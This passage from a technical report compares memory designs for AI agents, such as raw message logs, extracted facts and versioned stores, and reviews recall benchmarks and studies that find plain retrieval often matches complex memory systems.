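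ChatGPT moved in the same direction. OpenAI says the first version, from April 2024, saved memories only during a chat and relied on strong cues such as a request to remember a trip. Those memories often went out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it also calls dreaming, that draws on the chat history. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that the 2026 version builds on this process and writes a summary of what it has gathered about the user. OpenAI says one aim is to handle facts that expire without any new message, such as a note that someone is planning a birthday party for next Saturday. None of the designs above would retire that note by comparing it with later messages, because those messages may never mention the party.

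### An untouched log

The last design is the searchable log of unaltered messages that *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* defends. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design as the simplest and most widely used kind of agent memory. That design stores separate pieces of text, finds them by embedding search, and mostly just adds new ones.

The log keeps both Monday's message and Thursday's. On Friday the search returns some of the logged messages, and the shipping agent uses their dates and wording to work out which address is current. It gets the right answer only if the search returns Thursday's message. An agent that can search several times, as in the MemGPT tests, has a better chance of finding that message than one that searches once.

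Every other design can also be built from a log. If a better extraction model comes out next year, the shop can run it over the old messages to build new facts or a new graph, but the shop can't recover messages from a summary. A log contains no conclusions, though. Mem0 gives the example of someone who orders from the same Thai restaurant every Friday for two months. The store holds eight records of pad thai, and no single record is enough to decide where to book this person a dinner.

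### Choosing between the designs

**When to do the work.** Mem0's original version and A-MEM make model calls for every memory before anyone asks a question. A log needs no model calls when it stores a message, but the reader has to work through longer text for every question. Suppose extracting and reconciling the facts in one message takes w tokens, and reading facts instead of raw messages saves s tokens per question. Working at write time uses fewer tokens overall when the number of questions per message exceeds w/s. With w at 3,000 and s at 6,000, the shop needs more than one question for every two messages. Many customers write once and never return, so the shop would waste much of that work.

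At write time the model doesn't know what anyone will ask, so it has to guess which details will matter. A mistake made then affects every later answer, whereas a mistake at read time affects only one. On the other hand, write-time work can run in the background, and staff can inspect the result before an agent relies on it. It also helps when one fact changes another. A customer who moves to another country may need a different plug on the lamp, and a search for "plug type" is unlikely to find the message about the move. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) cites one system, CUPMem, that looks for such effects when it writes, and another, APEX-MEM, that only appends when it writes and resolves changes when a question arrives.

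A memory system can store facts or whole episodes. A fact is short and easy to match to a question, and it can combine several events. Du gives the example of a user who corrects the format of a date on three occasions, from which the system can conclude that the user prefers the day first. An episode, the record of one conversation or task, keeps the conditions and the reasons. The instruction to leave a parcel next door is more likely to survive in an episode than in a fact. Storing both, with each fact pointing to the episode it came from, takes little more storage and lets the reader check the fact.

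**Overwriting or keeping versions.** Overwriting leaves only one value, so the reader can't pick an old one by mistake. Keeping versions lets the shop answer questions about the past and undo mistaken changes, but the system has to hide old values from ordinary searches. TOKI, another system the clinical-agents paper cites, resolves contradictions and keeps the overridden facts in audit records. Anthropic's file versions work in a similar way. This approach seems the best default for addresses, but it makes deletion harder. When a customer asks to delete a memory, the system must also remove it from the old versions and the log, or it could rebuild the memory from them. OpenAI similarly warns that turning off ChatGPT's memory doesn't delete past chats, and that ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on.

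Du distinguishes three ways to decide what is worth keeping: fixed rules, a model following instructions, and a model trained for the job. Rules such as "summarize every 20 messages" are predictable and easy to debug, but they ignore what the messages contain. A model can recognize that an odd remark matters, but it can also miss this. Training a model by rewarding good results has produced useful behaviors, such as summarizing before the context window is full, but it is expensive. Most of the file-based products also let users and staff decide by reading and editing the notes.

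A shop knows in advance that every order has a delivery address, so it can give the address its own field, with dates, and require the agent to fill it in instead of relying on the model's judgment. It can keep the log for information nobody anticipated.

### Typical faults and their signs

The extraction model can invent facts, either by writing down something nobody said or by turning a guess into a statement. Mem0's current version gives what the agent says the same weight as what the user says. This fills a gap, but if an agent says "I've booked your flight for March 3" and the booking failed, the store may contain a false claim. To detect invented facts, testers look for memories that no message or tool result supports, so they need a link from each memory to its source. Ding and colleagues call the step of checking an item before storing it "the missing gate".

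Duplicates make the store grow faster than the number of facts customers have told it, and one fact takes up several places in the search results. They do the most harm after a correction, when the system fixes one copy and leaves the others.

When memory loses details, answers become vague, such as "the customer has asked for a different address" with no address. Ding and colleagues warn that consolidation can delete the one identifier or date that a later action needs, even though the summary still scores well on overall recall. Testers should therefore ask for exact strings, such as house numbers and order numbers, and compare the answers with the log.

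A system may still treat an old fact as current after a new one has replaced it. If it stores structured facts, a simple query can find relations that should have only one current value, such as an order's delivery address, but have two. Otherwise, testers can ask the same question in several wordings and see whether the answer switches between the old address and the new one. An old summary can also rank above newer evidence because it may match the search better.

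A system can also retire a fact that is still true. If the customer asks for a gift to go to a sister's address, a system that keeps one address per customer may mark Harbour Road as out of date. This error shows up as a fact whose end date matches the date of a one-off request.

A memory operation can also fail without producing an error. Jiang and colleagues list this "silent failure" among the problems of memory systems that run on open-weight models. Testers can catch it by comparing the store before and after a session that should have changed it.

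When the shipping agent prints the wrong label, the tester has to check both the prompt log and the store. For plain retrieval, the log was enough to find the cause. If Harbour Road isn't in the store, or Mill Lane is still marked as current, the fault is in writing or managing. If the store is right but Harbour Road never reached the prompt, the fault is in reading. If Harbour Road was in the prompt, the model didn't use it.

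## Testing recall of a long history against plain retrieval

Extracting facts or building a graph requires model calls for every message a customer sends to the shop. To know whether that work is worthwhile, the shop has to compare the resulting answers with those from plain retrieval over the raw history (the saved messages, unaltered). A recall benchmark provides a past record, questions about it and a way to score the answers. Testing both methods on the same benchmark shows how much the extra work improves the score.

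### Four recall benchmarks

Four such benchmarks differ mainly in who is talking and how much they say.

| Benchmark | Record | Size | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Chats between two invented people | 10 conversations of about 20,000 tokens | 1,540 usually scored |
| LongMemEval-S | One user's chats with an assistant | 500 histories of about 100,000 tokens | 500 |
| BEAM | One user's chats with an assistant | 100 conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens | 2,000 |
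| EverMemBench | Group chats at work | 5 projects, 4.2 million tokens in all | 2,400 |

LoCoMo (2024) is a set of conversations between pairs of language-model speakers, which were given personalities and timelines of life events. Human annotators checked that the conversations stayed consistent over the months they cover, according to *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026). *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) counts about 27 sessions per conversation. The full set has 1,986 questions. Among those usually scored, *AMA* (2026) counts 841 that need one fact from one session, 282 that combine facts from several places, 321 about dates and 96 that also need general knowledge. The other 446 are adversarial questions with false premises, which are usually left out of scoring, as in *RecMem* (2026). A LoCoMo score therefore rarely measures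 whether a system admits that it doesn't know.

A language model usually grades LoCoMo answers against a reference answer. Several groups use the same instructions, which tell the grader to be generous and accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer", although dates have to match. Read literally, these instructions would allow "Mill Lane" when the reference answer is "Harbour Road".

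Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) built *LongMemEval* starting from the questions. A language model proposed questions about invented users, and human experts rewrote them and recorded the evidence needed to answer each one. The model then played the user in a chat and mentioned the evidence only in passing. For instance, a user who had bought a car would ask for help with insurance instead of announcing the purchase. For each question, software mixes the one to six chats that contain the evidence with unrelated ones and dates them all. The S version uses about 50 chats per question and the M version uses 500.

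*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of the items. The question is how much discount the user will get on the next purchase at the shop FreshMart, and the reference answer is $5. The evidence is a remark that the user has been shopping there more often because 500 points earn a $5 discount.

LongMemEval also has questions about what the assistant said, the user's preferences, dates, and information spread over several sessions. Of the 500 questions, 78 involve a fact that has changed, as the customer's address did, and 30 have a false premise. Wu and colleagues graded the answers with GPT-4o, using separate instructions for each type of question, and its grades matched those of human experts more than 97% of the time.

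*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025), which introduced BEAM, criticises histories made by joining unrelated short sessions, because the abrupt changes of topic make the relevant part easy to separate from the rest. For BEAM, a model wrote a plan for each conversation, with a story, a cast of relatives and friends, and a date for every event, and then generated the messages in order. A 10-million-token conversation needs ten linked plans. A second model added contradictions, updated facts and standing instructions to the plans.

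Each BEAM conversation has 20 questions, two for each of ten abilities, such as putting events in order and noticing contradictions. People checked the questions and split each ideal answer into key facts. For nine of the ten abilities, a model grader gives each key fact 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score is the average. BEAM scores depend on the length of the conversations tested. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) used only 20 conversations of about 100,000 tokens.

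EverMemBench, introduced in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (2026), is closer to a workplace where several people and agents share information. It simulates group chats in which facts about one project are spread across speakers, channels and months. *EGCForest* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 170 participants and 51,023 messages over a year. Only 762 of its 2,400 questions test recall in the narrow sense. Another 1,097 involve applying remembered rules, such as noticing that a new instruction conflicts with an old one, and 541 involve matching a colleague's style, skills or role. *Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory* (2026) warns that a single average score across such different tasks is hard to interpret.

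### Early claims and weak baselines

Chhikara and colleagues, who built Mem0, reported that it scored 66.88% on LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 60.97% for their best RAG setup. Giving the model the whole conversation scored higher, at 72.90%, but required it to read about 20,000 tokens for every question. Tavakoli and colleagues also reported that LIGHT, which combines retrieval, recent messages and a running list of notes, beat the strongest alternative on BEAM by an average of 3.5% to 12.69%, depending on the model.

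Zhengye Bao, Shengtao Zhang and colleagues reviewed 14 earlier evaluations of this kind in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, the paper that argues for keeping the log unedited. They found that many had given plain retrieval very large chunks or very few of them. The table shows three of these evaluations, all with GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, next to the paper's own version of plain retrieval. Nemori and RecMem are memory systems like Mem0.

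| RAG setup tested by | Tokens per chunk | Chunks given to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemori's developers | 4,096 | – | 30.20% |
| RecMem's developers | about 2,048 | 3 | 49.68% |
| Mem0's developers | 256 | 2 | 60.97% |
| Bao and colleagues | 256 | 15 | 85.78% |

A LoCoMo session averages about 740 tokens, so a 4,096-token chunk covers five or six sessions, and one embedding has to represent all of them. With only two small chunks, the model can't answer a question that needs evidence from three places. The four setups also differ in their prompts and in how they rank chunks, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of chunk size or number. Weak settings can also spread between papers. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) copied Nemori's test setup, including the 4,096-token chunks.

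Many papers on memory systems don't compare them with RAG. He and colleagues checked about 16 and found that only three reported RAG results. That count misses at least the Mem0 paper, but it suggests that developers have mostly compared memory systems with each other.

Mem0's own figure is also disputed. Bao and colleagues averaged its published scores for the four question types, weighted by the number of questions, and got 62.14%, not 66.88%, which would reduce its lead over RAG to about one point. A later section covers other disputed scores and errors in the benchmarks' answer keys.

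### A stronger version of plain retrieval

Bao and colleagues call their baseline RAW-RAG. It makes no language-model calls until someone asks a question:

1. The software writes out each message with its date and speaker and cuts the text into 256-token chunks, each overlapping the last by 32 tokens.
2. It embeds the chunks and, when a question comes, finds the 128 with the highest cosine similarity.
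3. A cross-encoder scores those 128 against the question and keeps the best 15.
4. On most benchmarks, the software then replaces each chunk with the complete messages it came from, and gives these to the reader model with the question.

LoCoMo's conversations are so short that the embedding search filters out almost nothing. Each chunk adds 224 new tokens, so an average conversation of 20,000 tokens makes only about 90 chunks, and normally all of them reach the cross-encoder. The reader model then gets about 4,800 tokens on average, roughly a quarter of the conversation. LongMemEval-S does test the search, since its histories make about 460 chunks each.

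The instructions for these two benchmarks have the reader model do much of what a memory system would do when it writes to memory. Before answering, the model must list the relevant messages with their dates, convert expressions such as "last year" into actual dates, look for contradictions, and decide which message is the most recent.

Bao and colleagues compared RAW-RAG with a dozen memory systems in seven combinations of benchmark and reader model, and RAW-RAG came first in six. The table shows five of the seven. The other two use MEME, a test of changing facts, which the next section covers along with MemoryAgentBench.

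| Benchmark | Reader model | RAW-RAG | Best memory system | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | GPT-4o-mini | 89.07 | MemMachine, 88.12 | 72.30 |
| LoCoMo | GPT-4.1-mini | 93.70 | EverMemOS, 93.05 | 80.60 |
| LongMemEval-S | GPT-4.1-mini | 87.53 | Memora, 87.40 | 65.60 |
| MemoryAgentBench | GPT-4o-mini | 48.32 | Memora, 43.84 | too long |
| MemoryAgentBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 53.41 | Memora, 47.88 | too long |

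Only the MemoryAgentBench leads are large. The 0.13-point lead on LongMemEval amounts to less than one question in 500. When Bao and colleagues later repeated the LoCoMo test, new answers to questions whose retrieved text had not changed moved the overall score by 0.28 points. Some of the memory systems' scores also come from other papers, though Bao and colleagues matched their settings. The first three rows are best read as a tie between plain retrieval and the best memory systems. A tie still matters to a shop, because plain retrieval costs much less to build.

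MemMachine, which had the closest score on LoCoMo, also keeps the original messages alongside the facts it extracts. Systems that store only extracted facts or summaries generally did worse. Mem0 scored 66.88% on LoCoMo and MemU 61.15% with GPT-4o-mini.

RAW-RAG and Memora tied overall on LongMemEval, but their scores differed by type of question. RAW-RAG answered 98% of questions about what the assistant had said, compared with 79% for Memora, probably because Memora doesn't store everything the assistant says. On facts that had changed, Memora got 97% right and RAW-RAG 91%, a gap of five questions out of 78. Memora also led on questions about dates, 89.5% to 81.5%. So plain retrieval may be worse for a shop that mainly cares about customers' current addresses, despite the tied overall score.

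Some of that gap may come from sending too much text. Replacing chunks with complete messages gave the reader model over 11,000 tokens per question on LongMemEval. When Bao and colleagues skipped that step, the average fell to about 4,100 tokens, and accuracy rose to 95% on changed facts and 89% on dates. Some of the rise could be chance, because the rerun generated every answer again, but skipping the step takes no extra work and is worth trying.

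RAW-RAG did less well on PersonaMem-v2, which has 5,000 multiple-choice questions about which reply best suits a user's tastes and circumstances. It scored 49.62% and came third of seven systems, behind EverMemOS (53.25%) and MemOS (50.72%). Unlike RAW-RAG, both write a profile of each user. Two other systems that write profiles scored about 40%, so a profile alone isn't enough. Questions like these seldom resemble the messages that reveal a preference, so search has less to match.

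### What each added step did

Bao and colleagues then changed one part of RAW-RAG at a time and tested each version on MemoryAgentBench with GPT-4o-mini. The full version scored 48.32%.

| Change | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| No cross-encoder | −3.92 |
| Give the reader 1 chunk | −11.73 |
| Give the reader 5, 10, 30 or 60 chunks | −0.22 to −1.21 |
| Give the reader 120 chunks | −14.57 |
| Chunks of 128, 512 or 1,024 tokens | −0.28 to +0.04 |
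| Add a summary to each chunk | −5.81 |
| Link related chunks in a graph | −5.78 |
| Replace chunks with extracted facts | −19.62 |

The reader had enough text with as few as five chunks, and the chunk size hardly mattered. The poor results in earlier papers therefore seem to come from extreme settings. A developer who avoids those extremes doesn't need to tune much.

The large drop for extracted facts needs careful interpretation because the reader had far less text to work with. A model replaced each chunk's original text with up to six facts of at most 28 words each. The reader still received 15 items, but 15 facts contain at most 420 words plus a few short labels, compared with about 3,900 tokens of raw text. Most of the drop also came from one kind of task, in which the reader has to label a new item using labeled examples in the record, such as bank customers' questions with category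 numbers. Accuracy there fell from 47.68% to 15.37%. Turning examples into separate facts breaks the pairing of question and label. A shop that stores addresses wouldn't have that problem, and accuracy on ordinary retrieval questions fell less, from 67.85% to 57.25%.

Wu and colleagues found something similar in 2024. Replacing the conversation with facts extracted about the user lowered overall accuracy, although it helped with questions that combine several sessions. Using the facts only as extra search keys, while still giving the answering model the original messages, raised accuracy by 5.4%. Extracting facts seems to do the most harm when they replace the original text.

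To explain why RAW-RAG does well, Bao and colleagues split accuracy into two parts. Coverage is the share of questions for which the search returned enough evidence, and utilization is the share of those questions that the reader then answered correctly. Multiplying the two gives the share of all questions that a system answers correctly from sufficient evidence:

| System | Coverage | Utilization | Product |
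|---|---|---|---|
| RAW-RAG | 45.3% | 84.4% | 38.2% |
| Mem0 | 40.0% | 82.4% | 33.0% |
| EMem | 34.7% | 89.7% | 31.1% |
| MemU | 19.1% | 89.4% | 17.0% |

On MemoryAgentBench, coverage (how often the text given to the reader model contains enough evidence) varied by 26 points across seven systems, while utilization (how well the model uses that evidence) varied by 10. For most of these systems, then, finding or keeping the evidence is a bigger problem than reading it. EMem stores short statements about single events, which are easier for the reader model to use but too often lack the needed evidence. A model grader judged whether the evidence was sufficient, so the coverage figures depend on its judgment.

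### The cost of storing a history

Bao and colleagues timed six systems as each processed a single BEAM conversation of 1,710 messages, almost a million tokens, one message at a time. RAW-RAG finished in 20 minutes. MemOS, the next fastest, took 3 hours and 15 minutes, and Memora took nearly 27 hours.

In a smaller test with ten histories and 110 questions, RAW-RAG stored the histories much faster than Mem0 (50 seconds against 4,025) but took longer to search them (256 seconds against 118). Its searches took about 1.25 seconds more per question, presumably because of the cross-encoder. At that rate, Mem0 would save time overall only after about 3,200 questions about those ten histories. These figures leave out the time the reader takes to write an answer, and they depend on the speed of the online services that ran the models.

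The work of writing a history to memory looks more worthwhile when a benchmark includes more questions about that history. LongMemEval has one question per history, so a system processes about 100,000 tokens for a single answer. LoCoMo has about 154 scored questions per conversation, so the work is spread over many more answers. Most of the shop's customers are closer to LongMemEval, with few questions per history.

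### An audit of Mem0's updates and deletions

Bao and colleagues also checked whether a system that can revise its memories does so. They logged every ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NOOP decision by the original version of Mem0. UPDATE and DELETE made up 4.39% of 33,902 decisions on LoCoMo and 2.46% of 428,858 on LongMemEval. Many of these proposed changes were duplicates or malformed. Those that altered or removed stored text made up 1.90% of all decisions on LoCoMo and 1.34% on LongMemEval.

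They then disabled both operations by turning each UPDATE into an ADD and ignoring each DELETE. Accuracy on LoCoMo rose from 67.36% to 69.42% and did not fall on any type of question. The largest gain, 6.94 points, was on the 96 questions that need general knowledge.

The result shows that Mem0's revisions did not help on LoCoMo, but LoCoMo is a poor test of revisions because, as Wu and colleagues had noted, it doesn't cover reasoning about updated facts. If hardly any question depends on a change, a system loses little by ignoring changes, and mistaken deletions only hurt it. LongMemEval, which has 78 questions about changed facts, would have been a harder test, but Bao and colleagues report results with revisions switched off only for LoCoMo. The gain from switching them off is also modest, at about 32 questions from ten conversations. Still, Mem0's developers dropped updates and deletions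 in April 2026, citing lost information.

Wu and colleagues saw the same problem in a commercial product two years earlier. In August 2024, they had people chat with ChatGPT over three to six sessions and then ask it questions from LongMemEval. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered 58% correctly, compared with 92% when the same model could read the full conversations. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chats went on. The product has changed a good deal since then.

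### Eleven memory systems against one baseline

A wider comparison by He and colleagues came out in October 2026, the same month as Bao and colleagues' study. They ran 11 open-source memory systems on three benchmarks with three language models, for 99 results in total. The benchmarks were LongMemEval-S, a fifth of PersonaMem-v2, and a tenth of MINT-Eval. In MINT-Eval, the record is a stream of similar changes that are hard to tell apart, such as successive edits to a software project or a Wikipedia article. The models were Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.6-27B, and GPT-5.6 Luna at its low reasoning setting.

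The RAG baseline merges short messages into chunks of about 1,024 characters, searches them by keywords and embeddings, and sorts the results with a cross-encoder. In a two-round version, the model checks whether the chunks are sufficient and, if not, writes one more query.

Of the 99 results, 90 were below the two-round version. But that version isn't quite plain retrieval, because the model decides whether to search again. Compared with the one-round version, which is strictly plain retrieval, 75 results were lower, 22 were higher and two were equal.

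He and colleagues set the number of retrieved results separately for each memory system to make the comparison fair, because the same number can mean a few hundred tokens in one system and tens of thousands in another. The model saw at least as large a share of each system's store as it did with one-round RAG, which usually meant more results than the developers' default. With GPT-5.6 Luna on LongMemEval, A-MEM scored 73% with its default of five notes and 84% with fifteen. With Qwen3.6-27B, MemOS scored 45.6% on its default settings and 76.6% with reranking switched on. Poor settings can lower a memory system's score, just as they lowered RAG's in earlier papers.

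OpenViking was an exception because it stores a few very large items, and its results couldn't be matched in this way. Its scores, as much as 40 points below those of two-round RAG, are weak evidence about other designs.

The table gives the results with the strongest of the three models. The LongMemEval column covers only 100 questions, so each question is worth one point.

| GPT-5.6 Luna with | LongMemEval-S | PersonaMem-v2 | MINT-Eval |
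|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 17.6 | 28.5 | 8.5 |
| Whole history | 84.0 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
| One-round RAG | 82.0 | 45.1 | 29.9 |
| Two-round RAG | 90.0 | 48.4 | 34.5 |
| Best memory system | 84.0 | 45.9 | 38.4 |

### Gains and losses, question by question

An overall score hides the questions on which a memory system and RAG disagree. He and colleagues therefore compared each system with one-round RAG on every question. They call the questions that only the memory system answered correctly its benefit, and those that only RAG answered correctly its tax. If there are N questions,

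$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{memory}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{RAG}}=\frac{\text{benefit}-\text{tax}}{N}$$

SimpleMem, a system that rewrites conversations as short dated facts, is a typical case. With Qwen3.6-27B on LongMemEval, it scored 73.6% and RAG scored 77.6%. Its tax, the share of questions that RAG answered correctly and it missed, was 12%, or 60 of 500. Since it finished only 20 questions behind, it must have correctly answered 40 that RAG missed.

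Some of these gains and losses are due to chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question from the same text, as Ning measured. Counting the gains and losses between two slightly different RAG setups would show how many answers switch between right and wrong without any memory system.

One question that the model answered correctly with SimpleMem but not with RAG was whether the user had fixed a fence or trimmed some goats' hooves first. In separate chats, the user had mentioned fixing the fence "three weeks ago" and trimming the hooves "two weeks ago". SimpleMem converted both phrases to dates when it stored them. RAG retrieved the message about the fence, including the words "three weeks ago", but the model still got the order wrong.

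Memory-R2, a system trained to write short facts, got the FreshMart question wrong. It stored that the user shopped there because of a "500 points discount offer" but left out the amount, and it answered $1.

Rewriting records as dated sentences can help with one question and hurt with another. MemOS described each change to a software project in a dated sentence, which made it possible to find which version of a component the project used at a given moment. RAG missed the relevant change, which was buried in raw code. But MemOS also gave a change from 2016 a placeholder date in January 2024, then answered "2024" when asked about the year.

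### Where the losses come from

He and colleagues traced the losses to three causes. The first is that systems lose evidence when they write to memory. People compared 500 original messages with what each system had stored. MemoryOS, which keeps most messages whole, fully preserved 98.4% of them, compared with 79.6% for PlugMem and 72.6% for Memory-R2. Memory-R2 stored nothing from 6.6% of the messages.

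One test measured how much information is lost when messages are written to memory. It gave the model only the stored items that corresponded to the evidence for each question, so search errors could not affect the result. If accuracy is still lower than with the original messages, the writing step lost information. SimpleMem, OpenViking and Memory-R2 showed clear gaps of this kind on LongMemEval with the smallest model.

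MAGMA and LightMem kept the evidence but made it harder to find. When given the right items from their memory, the model did almost as well as with the original messages, but in normal use these systems scored far lower. He and colleagues confirmed this by repeating the search, each time leaving out what it had already returned, and counting the rounds needed to find all the evidence. In the first round, memory systems found all the evidence for fewer questions than RAG did.

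In individual cases, some systems had split one message into several facts, and the search returned only some of them. Others had buried the evidence in a long profile, or reworded it so that it no longer resembled the question. For example, a customer who writes "leave it next door" will probably later ask about "next door", which matches the original message better than a note that says "alternative delivery arrangement".

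The last cause is sensitivity to the model. He and colleagues used each of the three models to build each memory, then each of the three to answer questions from it. Changing the model that built the memory changed the scores noticeably, and switching to a weaker answering model lowered many systems' scores more than it lowered RAG's. A team that replaces its model every few months would have to rebuild such a memory or accept that notes written for one model may work poorly with another.

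Searching the raw history along with the memory, and letting a reranker choose from both sets of results, recovered much of the loss. On LongMemEval with Qwen3.6-27B, SimpleMem rose from 73.6% to 82.8%, higher than either version of RAG alone, and its tax fell from 12.0% to 5.2%. MemoryOS rose by 3 points and Mem-T, another trained system, by 5, though both stayed below two-round RAG. The combined systems also had more text to draw on, which may account for part of the improvement. Even so, the result supports keeping the raw history alongside any memory system a team builds.

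### Whether the tasks favor search

These benchmarks may be easy for a search engine. He and colleagues tested this with a crude method that uses no embeddings and no ranking by meaning. It picks the two rarest words in the question, looks for chunks that contain both or either, and fills the remaining space at random. On six of the 15 benchmarks they tried, this method scored over 50% with Qwen3.6-27B.

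| Benchmark | Two rarest words | Hybrid RAG |
|---|---|---|
| EverMemBench (multiple choice) | 68.2 | 82.7 |
| LoCoMo | 58.8 | 75.3 |
| MemoryAgentBench | 55.5 | 64.8 |
| LongMemEval-S | 46.2 | 77.6 |
| PersonaMem-v2 | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| MINT-Eval | 20.4 | 28.6 |

A memory system adds little when a search using the question's words finds the answer. Multiple-choice questions also give some credit for guessing, which probably raises the EverMemBench and PersonaMem-v2 figures.

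LongMemEval also leaves little room to improve on RAG. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 92.8% when it received exactly the messages it needed, and two-round RAG scored 90.0%, so even a perfect memory system could hardly have beaten RAG by more than about three points. A LongMemEval score can show that a memory system loses information, but with current models it can no longer show much benefit.

This argument works less well for PersonaMem-v2. The model scored 69.7% when given the right messages and 48.4% with two-round RAG, so a better system could have gained about 21 points. The best of the 11 systems scored 2.5 points below two-round RAG. The task gives systems plenty of room to infer preferences from scattered remarks, which many of them claim to do.

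MINT-Eval gives the best evidence for memory systems. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Mem-T scored 38.4% and PlugMem 37.8%, compared with 29.9% for one-round RAG and 34.5% for two-round RAG. Keyword search does badly because many entries in the record look alike. But the model scored 39.7% when given the whole history, slightly more than with either memory system. For records that fit in the context window, giving the model everything may be the baseline to beat, though it costs more per question.

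Neither group tested the strongest models available in late 2026. Stronger models might reduce the benefit of memory systems further, since they can work out more from raw messages, but they might also write better memories. The experiments don't show which effect is larger. Differences of a few points could also partly reflect grading errors, since the grader that He and colleagues used disagreed with people on about 5% of LongMemEval answers.

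The way LongMemEval builds its histories also favors search. Wu and colleagues filled each history with chats on unrelated subjects, chosen to avoid conflicts with the evidence, so a search for the FreshMart discount is unlikely to turn up other supermarket discounts. In a shop's log, almost every message concerns orders, deliveries and returns, and one regular customer might have given five delivery addresses over the years, some for gifts. Similar but wrong results would be common in such a log, and plain retrieval could do noticeably worse than its LongMemEval score suggests.

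## Testing whether memories last, change and disappear when they should

The recall benchmarks in the last section mostly ask about facts that never change. But the shop's customer has moved house. The memory system has to keep the address until Friday, replace it with the new one, and delete it if the customer asks. To check this, a tester has to write to the memory, change what it holds, and ask questions at several points along the way.

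The tester should question the system before each change as well as after it, because a system that never stored an address will seem to have deleted it. *MEME* (2026), a benchmark of 100 generated histories in which facts change, therefore gives credit for a deletion only if the system stated the fact correctly beforehand and stopped stating it afterward.

### Persistence

For the shop, the persistence test has four steps, and the right answer is 12 Mill Lane each time:

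1. On Monday the customer gives the support agent the address, and the tester asks for it in the same session.
2. The tester ends the session and asks in a new one.
3. The tester shuts down the software, starts it again and asks.
4. The tester adds several thousand messages from other customers, some of them living on Mill Lane or Mill Road, and asks again.

If the first wrong answer comes at step 2, the system probably either didn't save the address or hadn't finished saving it. If it comes at step 3, the address probably existed only inside the running program. The tester should also ask for something the customer never mentioned, such as a phone number, and the agent should reply that the shop doesn't have it.

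The search is the most obvious cause of a failure at step 4, but the writing step can fail too. To tell these apart, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) scored writing, updating and answering separately in *HaluMem*. They generated about 30,000 exchanges between 20 invented users and an assistant, and listed about 15,000 facts that a memory system should store from them. After each session they compared what the system had stored with the list. A longer version of the test adds irrelevant dialogue, which lengthens each user's history from about 160,000 tokens to a million. The table gives the percentage correct at each stage, with the shorter version first.

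| System | Facts stored | Updates made | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74 → 82 | 62 → 65 | 67 → 64 |
| Mem0 | 43 → 3 | 26 → 1 | 53 → 28 |
| Supermemory | 42 → 53 | 16 → 17 | 54 → 54 |
| Memobase | 15 → 6 | 5 → 4 | 35 → 34 |
| Zep | not measured | 47 → 37 | 55 → 50 |

Adding the irrelevant dialogue cut the share of facts Mem0 stored from 43% to 3%. A better search could not have recovered the facts it did not store. Mem0 has changed its method since this test, so the figures describe an older version.

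Nearly all the failed updates were omissions. Mem0 missed 74% of the updates in the shorter version and made fewer than 1% incorrectly. Chen and colleagues trace the omissions mainly to the writing step, because a system can't update an old fact it never stored.

MemOS did best, but several of the researchers work at MemTensor, the company that develops it. It also stored far more than the others, about 72,000 items in the shorter version compared with Mem0's 16,000. Chen and colleagues planted false facts that the assistant mentioned and the user never confirmed. MemOS ignored only 45% of these in the shorter version and 29% in the longer one.

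### MemoryAgentBench

Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, introduced MemoryAgentBench, which feeds long texts to a system one piece at a time, with an instruction to memorize each piece, and asks questions at the end. It tests four abilities:

- **Accurate retrieval** means finding a particular passage in long documents, chats or novels.
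- **Test-time learning** means picking up a task from examples in the history, such as labeling bank customers' questions or recommending films.
- **Long-range understanding** depends on a whole text, as in summarizing a novel or solving a detective story.
- **Selective forgetting** means answering from the newest version of a fact when the history also contains an older one.

The table compares scores from Hu and colleagues with October 2026 scores from *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, the RAW-RAG study by Bao and colleagues. All scores are percentages, and the last column shows the average across the four abilities.

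| Test | System and reader model | Retrieval | Learning | Long-range | Forgetting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | History that fits in the window, GPT-5-mini | 74.4 | 48.6 | 66.2 | 53.0 | 60.6 |
| Original | Keyword search, GPT-4o-mini | 60.5 | 44.5 | 35.6 | 25.5 | 41.5 |
| Original | Mem0, GPT-4o-mini | 32.6 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 10.0 | 21.1 |
| October 2026 | Mem0, GPT-4o-mini | 57.9 | 46.8 | 20.5 | 40.0 | 41.3 |
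| October 2026 | RAW-RAG, GPT-4o-mini | 67.9 | 47.7 | 31.7 | 46.0 | 48.3 |
| October 2026 | Memora, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.1 | 50.7 | 31.8 | 34.0 | 47.9 |
| October 2026 | RAW-RAG, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.8 | 50.4 | 33.5 | 54.0 | 53.4 |

Mem0's average score nearly doubled between the two tests, although both used the same reader model. Hu and colleagues fed it text in pieces of 4,096 tokens to limit cost, and the software had probably changed between the tests. A single published score for a memory system is therefore weak evidence of how well the product works.

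With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RAW-RAG and Memora score within two points of each other on every ability except forgetting, where RAW-RAG leads by 20. RAW-RAG never removes anything, so its lead doesn't come from deleting old information. The benchmark requires a system to find both the old and new versions and choose the newer one, which a reader model can do from raw text.

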